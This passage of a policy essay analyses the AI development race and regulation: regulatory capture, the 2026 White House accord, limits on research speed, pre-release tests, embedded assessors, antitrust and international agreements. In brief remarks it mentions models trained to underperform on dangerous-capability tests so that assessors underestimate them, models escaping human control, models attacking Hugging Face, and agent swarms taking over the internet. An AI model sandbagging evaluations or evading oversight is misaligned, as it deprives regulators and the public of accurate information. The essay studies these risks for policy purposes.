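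The gap between opinion and law is consistent with a 2014 study by the political scientists Martin Gilens and Benjamin Page. They compared public opinion with the outcome of 1,779 policy questions in the United States and found that the views of average citizens had almost no effect once they accounted for the views of rich people and organised interests. Later researchers pointed out that rich and middle-income Americans usually agree, and that when the two groups disagreed, the rich got their way only about 53 percent of the time.

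Polls also leave out tradeoffs. People who say they want slower AI may change their minds if it means losing a pension or a medicine, and "slower" does not specify which tests a law should require. The election gives Congress another chance. The day after the vote, Democrats looked likely to hold as many as 56 seats in the Senate and 261 in the House. That is a large majority, but ending a filibuster takes 60 senators, and overriding a veto takes 67 senators and 290 representatives. A strong law will therefore need Republican votes, and probably Trump's signature.

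### The argument that regulation protects large companies

Market liberals would be content for Congress to do nothing. Their classic text is a 1971 article in which the economist George Stigler argued that industries generally acquire regulation and shape it for their own benefit. A large company can gain from a rule without bribing anybody, because many rules cost its smaller competitors nearly as much.

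Suppose safety tests, lawyers and audits cost every AI developer $20 million a year. That is 0.03 percent of Anthropic's revenue, but 20 percent of the revenue of a start-up that earns $100 million. Investors would be less willing to back the start-up, and Anthropic would face one fewer competitor.

The EU's privacy law, the GDPR, hurt small companies more than large ones after it took effect in 2018. Garrett Johnson, Scott Shriver and Samuel Goldberg found that websites cut the number of outside technology companies they used by about 15 percent, and that the market for those services became more concentrated as Google's share grew. Rebecca Janssen and colleagues estimated that about a third of the apps in Google's store disappeared and that the number of new ones fell by half. The GDPR may still have been worthwhile, since some of the lost apps presumably abused people's data.

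Frontier AI is different because a company already needs billions of dollars of computing power to compete, so $20 million of paperwork would add little to what keeps newcomers out. Legislators can also exempt small companies, as California did with its $500 million revenue threshold. But a model's danger does not depend on its owner's revenue. If cheaper training lets a small company build something as dangerous as today's frontier models, an exemption meant to protect competition would leave the public exposed. Open-source developers are in an even harder position, because they may have no revenue to pay for tests and cannot recall a model once people have downloaded it.

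Market liberals assume that more competitors are better, which may be true for prices but not for safety. A rule that left only two or three developers could make AI safer while giving those developers the economic and political power that AI Now worries about. To avoid both problems, a government would have to restrain the remaining companies' prices and influence as well as their speed, as many countries do with electricity networks.

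### Bootleggers and Baptists

In 1983 the economist Bruce Yandle used the phrase "bootleggers and Baptists" to explain how selfish and moral motives can lead different groups to support the same regulation. His example was laws against selling alcohol on Sundays. Baptists supported them because they wanted less drinking, and bootleggers, who sold alcohol illegally, supported them because they closed the legal shops for a day. The bootleggers could stay quiet while the Baptists made the moral case, and politicians could please both groups. Andreessen applied the idea to AI in June 2023, casting people who sincerely fear AI as the Baptists and AI executives as the bootleggers who want regulation for selfish reasons.

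The alliance matters most for the details of a law. The 1977 amendments to the Clean Air Act led regulators to require expensive scrubbers, which clean a power station's smoke, even at new plants that burned low-sulphur coal. Environmentalists wanted cleaner air, and eastern mining interests wanted to stop power stations from switching to cleaner western coal. Pollution was a real problem, but the country paid more than necessary to reduce it.

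Anthropic faces this accusation most often. In October 2025 David Sacks, then the White House's AI adviser, said the company was "running a sophisticated regulatory capture strategy based on fear-mongering". A month later Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist, accused it of scaring people so governments would regulate open-source models out of existence. Quartz was more sympathetic to Amodei's essay *The Adolescence of Technology* but still called the timing of its warnings "marketing-grade", because Anthropic updated its chatbot on the same day.

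Amodei replied to Sacks that Anthropic had supported SB 53, which exempts companies with less than $500 million in revenue. He added that start-ups are among Anthropic's most important customers, so it would make no sense for the company to harm them. His reply is convincing about start-ups that use Claude, but less so about those that might compete with it. It does not address larger rivals, whom Anthropic might hope to slow down.

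Four AI chatbot subscribers have taken a version of this complaint to court. They sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI (the new name for Musk's AI business) after Anthropic and OpenAI said in September 2026 that they would slow down. The subscribers allege that the companies broke competition law by coordinating the slowdown, according to Lau and colleagues. The theory makes some sense, because a cartel can profit by holding back better products, just as it can by raising prices. But companies trying to avoid a catastrophe would also slow down together, so the court will need evidence beyond the slowdown to tell the two motives apart.

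Critics accuse OpenAI of supporting regulation in public and opposing it in private. Altman told the Senate in May 2023 that a government agency should license powerful AI models. A month later, Time magazine reported that OpenAI had lobbied the EU to weaken its AI Act. In May 2025 Altman told senators that requiring developers to get government approval before releasing AI would be "disastrous". Alex Bores, who sponsored New York's frontier AI law, says technology companies have a long history of "messaging one thing" and paying lobbyists to do the opposite. Axios reports that he pointed to OpenAI's efforts to weaken or defeat mandatory outside audits in several states, including Massachusetts.

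OpenAI replies that it is working on safeguards that governments do not yet require, including a formal policy for publicly reporting serious incidents. It could also fairly say that a company may want regulation and still oppose a badly written bill, or prefer one federal law to 50 state ones. But OpenAI has put less effort into pushing for a mandatory federal audit than into opposing the state versions, which makes this defense harder to believe.

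### Checking a proposal against its author's interests

Outsiders cannot observe an executive's motives, but they can check whether a company's proposal would bind the company itself, whether it would cost the company anything, and whether the company's lobbying matches its public statements.

| Proposal | Would it bind the author? | What would it cost the author? | Does the lobbying match? |
|---|---|---|---|
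| Anthropic: support for SB 53 | Yes | Little, because it already published a safety framework | Mostly. It endorsed the bill before it passed, but had asked for a weaker SB 1047 |
| Anthropic: no advanced chips for China | Barely. It binds chipmakers and their customers | Little, and it holds back Chinese rivals | Yes |
| Anthropic: a waiting period of 60 to 90 days for everyone | Yes, if it becomes law | Some delay, though rivals would wait too | Partly. Acting alone, it adopted 14 days |
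| OpenAI: extend SB 53 to models in training | Yes | Some monitoring, much of which it had already begun | Partly. It opposed the original law and resisted audits elsewhere |
| Leading the Future: one federal law instead of state laws | Depends on the federal law | Nothing, if the federal law is weaker | Yes. It campaigns for this openly |

The chip controls deserve the most suspicion, since Anthropic would bear little of the cost and gain a good deal. But there is also a serious security argument for them. The waiting period is less suspect, though a rule that slows everybody benefits a leading company more than its rivals because it preserves that company's lead. OpenAI's amendment is encouraging because it covers the kind of incident that embarrassed the company. However, OpenAI asked for it a month after the attack, when California was likely to tighten the law anyway.

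A company's internal conduct can reveal more than its lobbying. According to a New York Times report of September 29, 2026, which Lau and colleagues summarise, OpenAI employees warned that the company was supervising its model tests too loosely, but executives dismissed the warnings to avoid delaying releases. If the report is accurate, OpenAI was less careful in private than its public statements suggested. This would also support the case for mandatory audits, which could have brought such warnings to someone outside the company.

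These checks can mislead in both directions. A company may propose a rule that costs it little because it is already careful, and that rule can still do a lot of good by making careless rivals catch up. A company can also propose an expensive, useless rule because it knows no legislature will pass it.

### Why a selfish motive does not make an argument false

Suppose a company that sells flood insurance warns a town that its river is about to flood. The company hopes to sell more policies, but that doesn't affect whether the river will flood. The town should discount the warning and go and check the river.

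Bayes' rule shows how large the discount should be:

odds after the warning = odds before × (chance of a warning if the danger is real ÷ chance of a warning if it is not)

Suppose someone thinks there is a 20 percent chance that frontier AI is very dangerous, which is odds of 1 to 4. If Anthropic would issue the same warnings whether or not they were true, the estimate stays at 20 percent. If Anthropic is three times as likely to warn when the danger is real, the odds rise to 3 to 4, or about 43 percent. A selfish motive brings that multiple closer to 1, so the warning counts for less. The warning would be evidence of safety only if Anthropic were *more* likely to issue it when AI was harmless, and nobody has given a reason to think that.

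Commercial interests matter less when other people can check the claim. Hugging Face could confirm from its own systems that OpenAI's models had attacked it, so nobody has to trust an AI company about that. Amodei's forecast that a swarm of agents could take over the internet within a year rests much more on his judgement and on what Anthropic knows privately. His interests are a good reason to doubt the forecast and to let independent testers see the evidence.

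Motives also matter when someone writes the rule. A company can be right that outside audits are necessary and still prefer a definition of "qualified auditor" that fits the firms it already works with, or a test that its own model passes. Legislators can accept the company's argument for audits but let people with no stake in the result decide what the auditors must check.

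## Rules that would change the incentive to race

In Gan's race model, a company deciding whether to slow down weighs the income it would postpone, the chance of winning that it would give up to rivals, and the danger it would remove, counting only the share it would bear itself. A rule can change the incentive to race by changing any of these, or it can take the choice of speed away from the company. Other rules can still make AI safer, but companies will go on racing.

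### The White House accord

On September 29, 2026, President Trump and six executives signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, "super intelligence" being the administration's new term for AI. The executives were Sundar Pichai of Google, Dario Amodei of Anthropic, Mark Zuckerberg of Meta, Greg Brockman of OpenAI, Elon Musk of xAI and Jensen Huang of Nvidia. As Mascellino (2026) explains in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, companies that train and deploy frontier models should set up four layers of control:

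1. Internal controls monitor what the models can do and whether they behave as intended, during training as well as in use.
2. An internal team checks that these controls work and that staff fix the problems they find.
3. An independent outside auditor or evaluator assesses the controls.
4. An independent committee of the board receives everybody's reports and makes sure that the company acts on them.

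The companies also agreed to meet regularly to set safety standards. The accord has no limit on speed and no penalties, so only a company's own directors can enforce it. Trump called it "morally binding". *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) reports that Amodei told reporters it was only "a start". *White House unveils ‘super intelligence’ executive order and industry accord* (Robles, 2026) reports that the vice president praised the administration's preference for working with AI companies instead of regulating them. The accord leaves room for a later law, but a law that copied the four layers would still let each company choose its own speed.

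Gan models what would happen if every company raised its safety research from 5 to 25 percent of its computing power. If they all kept to their old speed, the probability of catastrophe in the main scenario would fall from 75 to about 46 percent, by the model's formulas. But better safety research makes speed less dangerous, so each company goes faster, raising its research on stronger models from 50 to 75 percent of computing power. The risk then falls only to 53.6 percent. With the same safety effort but the best common speed, the risk would be 4.1 percent.

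Companies that use 75 percent of their chips to build stronger models and 25 percent for safety have none left to serve customers. Gan's model allows this because it leaves out revenue from customers, but Anthropic could not do it, because it needs revenue to pay its computing bills. The speedup would therefore probably be smaller in practice than in the model, and the risk would end up between 46 and 53.6 percent. That is much lower than a risk of 75 percent, but the accord doesn't require any company to use 25 percent of its chips for safety.

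### A common limit on research speed

The most direct remedy is to limit how fast every company can develop AI. *How to pace the US frontier*, published in August 2026 by the AI Futures Project, whose forecasters supplied Gan's scenario, proposes several ways to do this. The first is a pause as a stopgap. Next, companies would have to reserve minimum shares of their computing power for customers and safety research, or use only models at least nine months old for AI research. The eventual goal is a ceiling on risk. The federal government would enforce all of these through auditors working inside the companies, and the AI Futures Project thinks it could begin with little preparation.

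The suggested minimums, 70 percent of computing power for customers and 25 percent for safety research, leave 5 percent for building stronger models. The table compares these minimums with other rules in Gan's main scenario. The last row and most of the lengths come from applying the model's formulas, and the other figures are Gan's.

| Rule for all three companies | Computing power spent on stronger models | Length of takeoff | Probability of catastrophe |
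|---|---|---|---|
| None | 50% | 18 months | 75% |
| 25% for safety research, speed left free | 75% | 16 months | 54% |
| At most 10% for stronger models | 10% | 28 months | 52% |
| At most 5% for stronger models | 5% | 33 months | 40% |
| At most 5% for stronger models, and 25% for safety research | 5% | 33 months | 12% |

Safety effort and a speed limit achieve much more together than either does alone, because the limit gives the extra safety research time to work and stops companies from using that research to go faster. The 12 percent is probably too optimistic, because the AI Futures Project assumes that safety research will also help companies build stronger models, about as much as another 5 percent of computing power would. Under that assumption, the formulas give about 19 percent.

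Companies would look for loopholes. A company could sell computing power to an outside firm, count this as serving customers, and buy back training data that the firm had made with it. The AI Futures Project would therefore bar companies from buying AI-generated data or training on data from customers. It also expects regulators to struggle to distinguish safety research from work on stronger models, so it would make companies publish whatever they do with the safety chips. A company that used those chips to improve its models would then pay the full cost and share the benefit with every competitor. However, companies might keep their best methods out of safety experiments to avoid revealing them, which would make the experiments less relevant to the real systems.

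Fixed shares also add most of the extra time early in the takeoff, when models are less dangerous. In Gan's scenario, if development runs at full speed, three quarters of the danger comes in the last three months. The nine-month rule slows progress more at the end, when the newest models would speed up research most. It would also let the public use a model before its developer uses it to build a successor. But auditors would have to look at what each model is doing and decide whether it counts as AI research.

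The risk ceiling would change the incentive most, because a company could go faster by becoming safer. Several outside assessors would estimate the risk each company poses, and the government would average their estimates. The suggested ceiling of about 1 percent a month is very loose by the standards of other industries. US aviation rules, for example, allow about one catastrophic failure in a billion flight hours.

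A ceiling depends on the assessors' judgement, so companies would put pressure on them. A government could also use those judgements to punish a company it disliked, which is harder with a computing share that applies to everyone. This is a realistic worry in the United States, where the government labelled Anthropic a supply-chain risk after a dispute over military use.

Amodei wants legislation too. In September he proposed outside evaluators inside every frontier company, then limits on the rate of progress within democratic countries, then an attempt at agreement with authoritarian ones. His November essay added an outline for a US law, including the waiting period of 60 to 90 days. A waiting period reduces the reward for finishing first, since the leader cannot immediately use its new model to extend its lead. Its weak point is the definition of a finished model, because a company could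 keep a model officially in training for another month while researchers used it every day.

Anthropic has itself adopted a 14-day version of the rule, and The Straits Times reports that this period could grow over time. Constantin (2026) reports in *Anthropic’s next model slips to January as Amodei seeks a speed limit* that the company also postponed the main training of its next model by at least six weeks, to January, and moved more than 100 staff to safety work. Parekh notes that the shares were up about 8 percent in early trading on the news. This is evidence against the idea that shareholders punish any delay, but it is weak, because it covers only one morning's trading and the shares had fallen below their offer price the week before.

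Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, is less impressed with Anthropic's strategy of leading by example. By staying in front, the company encourages its rivals to copy its safety practices but also to hurry, and Mowshowitz considers even the best of those practices badly inadequate. He agrees with Amodei that a federal law should set a minimum that states can exceed, and that obeying it should not protect a company from lawsuits.

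### Tests before release

In June 2026 Amodei proposed that qualified outsiders test whether every model above a certain size could help with cyberattacks or biological weapons, escape human control, or automate AI research in ways that make the other dangers worse. The government could block a model that failed. The testers could work for a public agency, like the one that certifies aircraft, or for private organisations that the government authorises and inspects. Amodei also wants safeguards against political favouritism.

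If every model waits the same number of weeks for its test, the companies stay in the same order and have as much reason to hurry as before. The incentive changes when a careless company fails and has to try again. In Gan's main scenario, a company that loses three months this way has its chance of winning the prize drop from 33 to about 28 percent. Including the cost of waiting, it loses about 8 percent of its expected value. For a company worth $1.75 trillion, that is roughly $140 billion, far more than any fine in current AI law. A company that skimped on safety to save a few weeks could then expect to lose more than it gained, provided that the test detects the skimping.

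A test has little effect if the tester cannot stop a release. One proposed US framework would require companies to submit models to CAISI, a testing centre in the Commerce Department, before release. But CAISI could not block a model, and a company could go ahead if the centre missed its deadline. *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (Institute for Security and Technology, 2026) observes that the rule would therefore be only as strong as the agency's staffing. Companies that release models more often than the agency can test them would face hardly any constraint.

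Tests before release also come too late to prevent accidents in the laboratory. Amodei's later proposals for evaluators and waiting periods partly address this problem.

### Outside assessors inside companies

A company might agree to slow down if it could be sure its rivals were doing the same. Outside assessors with access to a company's internal systems could provide that assurance. Amodei calls them key to verifying any promise about pace and compares them to the supervisors that regulators place inside banks.

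On October 15, 2026, Anthropic gave six people from METR access similar to an employee's. Anthropic cannot veto their reports but can require narrow redactions. In November, OpenAI made agreements with METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. The four organisations publish independently, but OpenAI can remove confidential information and ask for delays.

These are contracts, and neither company has to offer the same access next year. The assessors can report that a company is moving too fast but cannot make it stop. They may also become reluctant to offend a company that decides whether to invite them back. The redactions may remove what outsiders most need to know, as happened with METR's study of how fast Anthropic was speeding up. A law could fix several of these problems by requiring access, letting a regulator choose the assessors, and giving the regulator the unredacted report.

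### Fewer companies, fewer chips or a public developer

Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues name four other policies that can improve welfare in their race model, though only in some circumstances.

**Consolidation.** A race with fewer competitors is less dangerous, and competition authorities could reduce the number by allowing mergers. Customers would probably pay more, and a few executives would have even greater power. Mergers are also hard to undo.

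**Limits on resources.** A government could ration chips or electricity. In the model, giving every company more resources always brings AGI sooner, so rationing delays it. But rationing could make AGI either safer or more dangerous when it arrives, because the effect reverses at the critical market size, above which companies can expect to lose by reaching AGI. Nobody knows whether the real market is above or below that size.

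A promise to go slowly influences rivals only if they believe it. Anthropic's old promise to pause was a poor commitment device because Anthropic could rewrite it. A stronger one might require a company to deposit money with a third party, who would give it away if the company broke its word, or let outsiders veto a training run. It would be difficult to find companies willing to sign such an agreement.

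**A cautious public developer.** A government could fund its own developer and have it spend more on safety than a private company would. If the public developer has a good chance of winning the race, a careless company is less likely to win it. But the public developer would also be another competitor, which normally makes a race worse, and a government in the lead might not stay cautious if it feared China.

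Some proposals go further and combine consolidation with public ownership. In 2023 Jason Hausenloy, Andrea Miotti and Claire Dennis proposed a Multinational AGI Consortium, a single international laboratory that would develop the most advanced AI while member states banned everyone else from doing so. This would remove the commercial race completely, but only if nearly every capable country joined. The world would then depend on one organisation's judgement.

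### Sharing the prize

A government could make winning the race less valuable without changing the number of companies. The best-known proposal is the windfall clause, which Cullen O'Keefe and colleagues developed in 2020. A company promises in advance to give away a growing share of its profits if they become enormous, for example more than 1 percent of the world's output. Companies might agree because such profits seem unlikely when they sign.

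Whether profit-sharing slows the race depends on how it is designed. If the companies in Gan's main scenario had to pool half of the prize and divide it equally, each would put only about 8 percent of its computing power into stronger models, and the probability of catastrophe would fall from 75 to 49 percent without any limit on speed. That is a larger reduction than Gan's companies achieve by raising their safety research to 25 percent.

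Taxing everything AI companies earn at the same rate would not slow the race. It would shrink the reward for winning and the value of coming second by the same proportion, so each company's best speed would stay the same. A public stake of, say, 20 percent in every company would not slow the race either, unless the government used its votes to slow the companies down. Amodei suggests taxing AI companies to pay for income support if many people permanently lose their jobs. The tax could help those people a great deal, but it would slow the race only if it fell more heavily on the winner.

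Tax authorities would struggle to measure the profits from AI. Google could attribute them to its advertising business, and any company could move them abroad. A tax also can't redistribute the influence or fame that comes with building the first AGI, which may matter to founders who already have more money than they can spend.

### Whether rivals may legally agree to slow down

Competition law forbids many agreements between rivals, and an agreement to develop products more slowly looks a lot like the kind it was written to prevent. Under the Sherman Act of 1890, American courts condemn agreements to fix prices or restrict output without considering their benefits. They judge most other agreements by the "rule of reason", weighing the harm to competition against the benefits.

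Good intentions do not exempt an agreement among competitors from US antitrust law. In 1978 the Supreme Court ruled against a professional society that had forbidden its engineers to compete on price. The society argued that low bids would lead to dangerous bridges and buildings. The court replied, in effect, that Congress had chosen competition, and that an industry could not exempt itself because it thought competition was unsafe. AI companies that agreed to slow down to protect the public would be making an argument similar to the society's.

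Antitrust authorities have good reasons to be suspicious when competitors coordinate the pace of a technology. In 1969 the US Justice Department accused American carmakers of conspiring to delay pollution controls, and they settled without admitting it. In 2021 the European Commission fined BMW and Volkswagen €875 million for agreeing with Daimler not to compete on cleaning diesel exhaust better than the law required. In both cases the authorities thought the coordination had harmed the public.

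Joint safety standards are easier to defend under antitrust law. Gan cites Justice Department guidance that applies the rule of reason to qualifying joint research and standard-setting. Gan also suggests treating agreements about the pace of research differently from agreements about prices or output, but notes a law firm's warning that the regular meetings planned under the White House accord may raise competition concerns. Chatbot subscribers are already suing four AI companies over their alleged slowdown.

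Companies can avoid most of this antitrust risk if the government sets the rule. They may lobby together for a limit on the pace of AI development, because American law protects joint petitions to the government, and obeying the resulting statute would not be a conspiracy. Congress can also grant an exemption. In 2020 the US government used the Defense Production Act to let makers of medical supplies coordinate during the pandemic under official supervision. Amodei acknowledges that some useful forms of coordination are "legally challenging" without government support. Competition law therefore seriously impedes private pacts but hardly affects regulation. It also does not stop a company from slowing down on its own.

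### Catching a company that cheats

A limit on the pace of AI development gives a company more to gain by cheating, because its competitors are held back. Suppose a common rule allows three companies to each spend 5 percent of their computing power on stronger models, and one secretly spends 10 percent. By Gan's formulas, it finishes five months early, and its chance of winning the prize rises from 33 to 42 percent. Without the limit, an extra 5 percent of computing power would gain it only about half a month.

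A company that cheats is about 6 percent better off, even after allowing for the extra danger it creates for itself. If inspectors had an even chance of catching it, a fine would have to exceed 12 percent of the company's value to deter it. For a company worth $1.75 trillion, that is about $210 billion, which no regulator is likely to impose. Catching the company early would be more practical, and it matters more than the size of the fine because a company that inspectors stop after a month has gained very little.

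Enforcing this within one country looks feasible. Five percent of a million chips is 50,000, which is a lot to hide from auditors who can see what the data centres are running. Employees might also report violations, and the AI Futures Project thinks staff interviews and whistleblower protections could be enough if penalties were harsh. Software could also help. Some chips have a protected area that can certify which program ran on them, and a mathematical technique called a zero-knowledge proof lets a company prove a fact about its computing without revealing its secrets.

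Ideas are harder to inspect than chips, so during a pause researchers could still find ways to run models more cheaply, and a company could stockpile training data to use when the pause ends. Companies may also train models to do badly on tests of dangerous abilities so that assessors underestimate their progress. The AI Futures Project expects auditors to catch this by giving the models extra training on the tested tasks and using AI to search the company's research for signs of deception. Nobody has yet tried these methods against a frontier company determined to cheat.

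Governments can hide things that companies cannot. A state could build a secret data centre, tamper with monitoring equipment or order its engineers to keep quiet. Inspectors would need hardware that is difficult to fake, such as devices that measure the traffic between chips. Training a large model usually requires much more of this traffic than serving customers does, so the devices could reveal forbidden training without showing what customers asked. The devices would not reveal chips that the inspectors did not know about.

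### Agreement between countries

On November 30, 2026, British Prime Minister Andy Burnham proposed a "Manchester Compact" on AI that would cover human oversight, disclosure of risks and incidents, independent checks and beneficial uses. Britain will seek support for the compact in 2027, when it chairs the G20, a group of large economies that includes the United States and China.

Shared rules on disclosure could make it easier for countries to trust each other's AI companies. But the proposal, as Burnham outlined it, does not limit the speed of AI development, and the G20 has no power to punish a member that ignores its declarations. The proposal's effect on the race would depend on whether governments wrote it into their own laws. Burnham has so far put international principles ahead of a British AI law, so it is unclear which government would legislate first.

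The United States is the largest obstacle. Trump has rejected calls to work with China on AI safety, although the two countries have agreed to warn each other of serious incidents. Amodei welcomes the warning system but wants more cooperation, alongside continued chip export controls. IFP, a Washington think tank, recommends using the existing dialogue with China to write joint guidelines on rapid AI progress and prepare ways to verify a future agreement. This would not commit either side to slowing down, so a president who opposes limits could still accept it.

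A US limit could still help even if China did not adopt one. The AI Futures Project puts the American lead at four to eight months, but estimates that China would need about a year to catch up if the United States stopped, because Chinese companies learn a great deal from American models and research and would slow down too. American companies could also use the time to protect their models from theft, since their lead is worth little if China can steal the models. In Gan's main scenario, a year's delay under a common rule cuts the risk by more than a third.

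An international agreement could last for years or even decades, but it would take longer to set up because the United States and China would have to agree on inspectors. Countries would also keep accumulating chips while the agreement held. If it collapsed, they could use all of those chips for research at once, and AI might advance faster than it would have without one. The AI Futures Project therefore wants each side to be able to destroy the other's computing power if the agreement breaks down.
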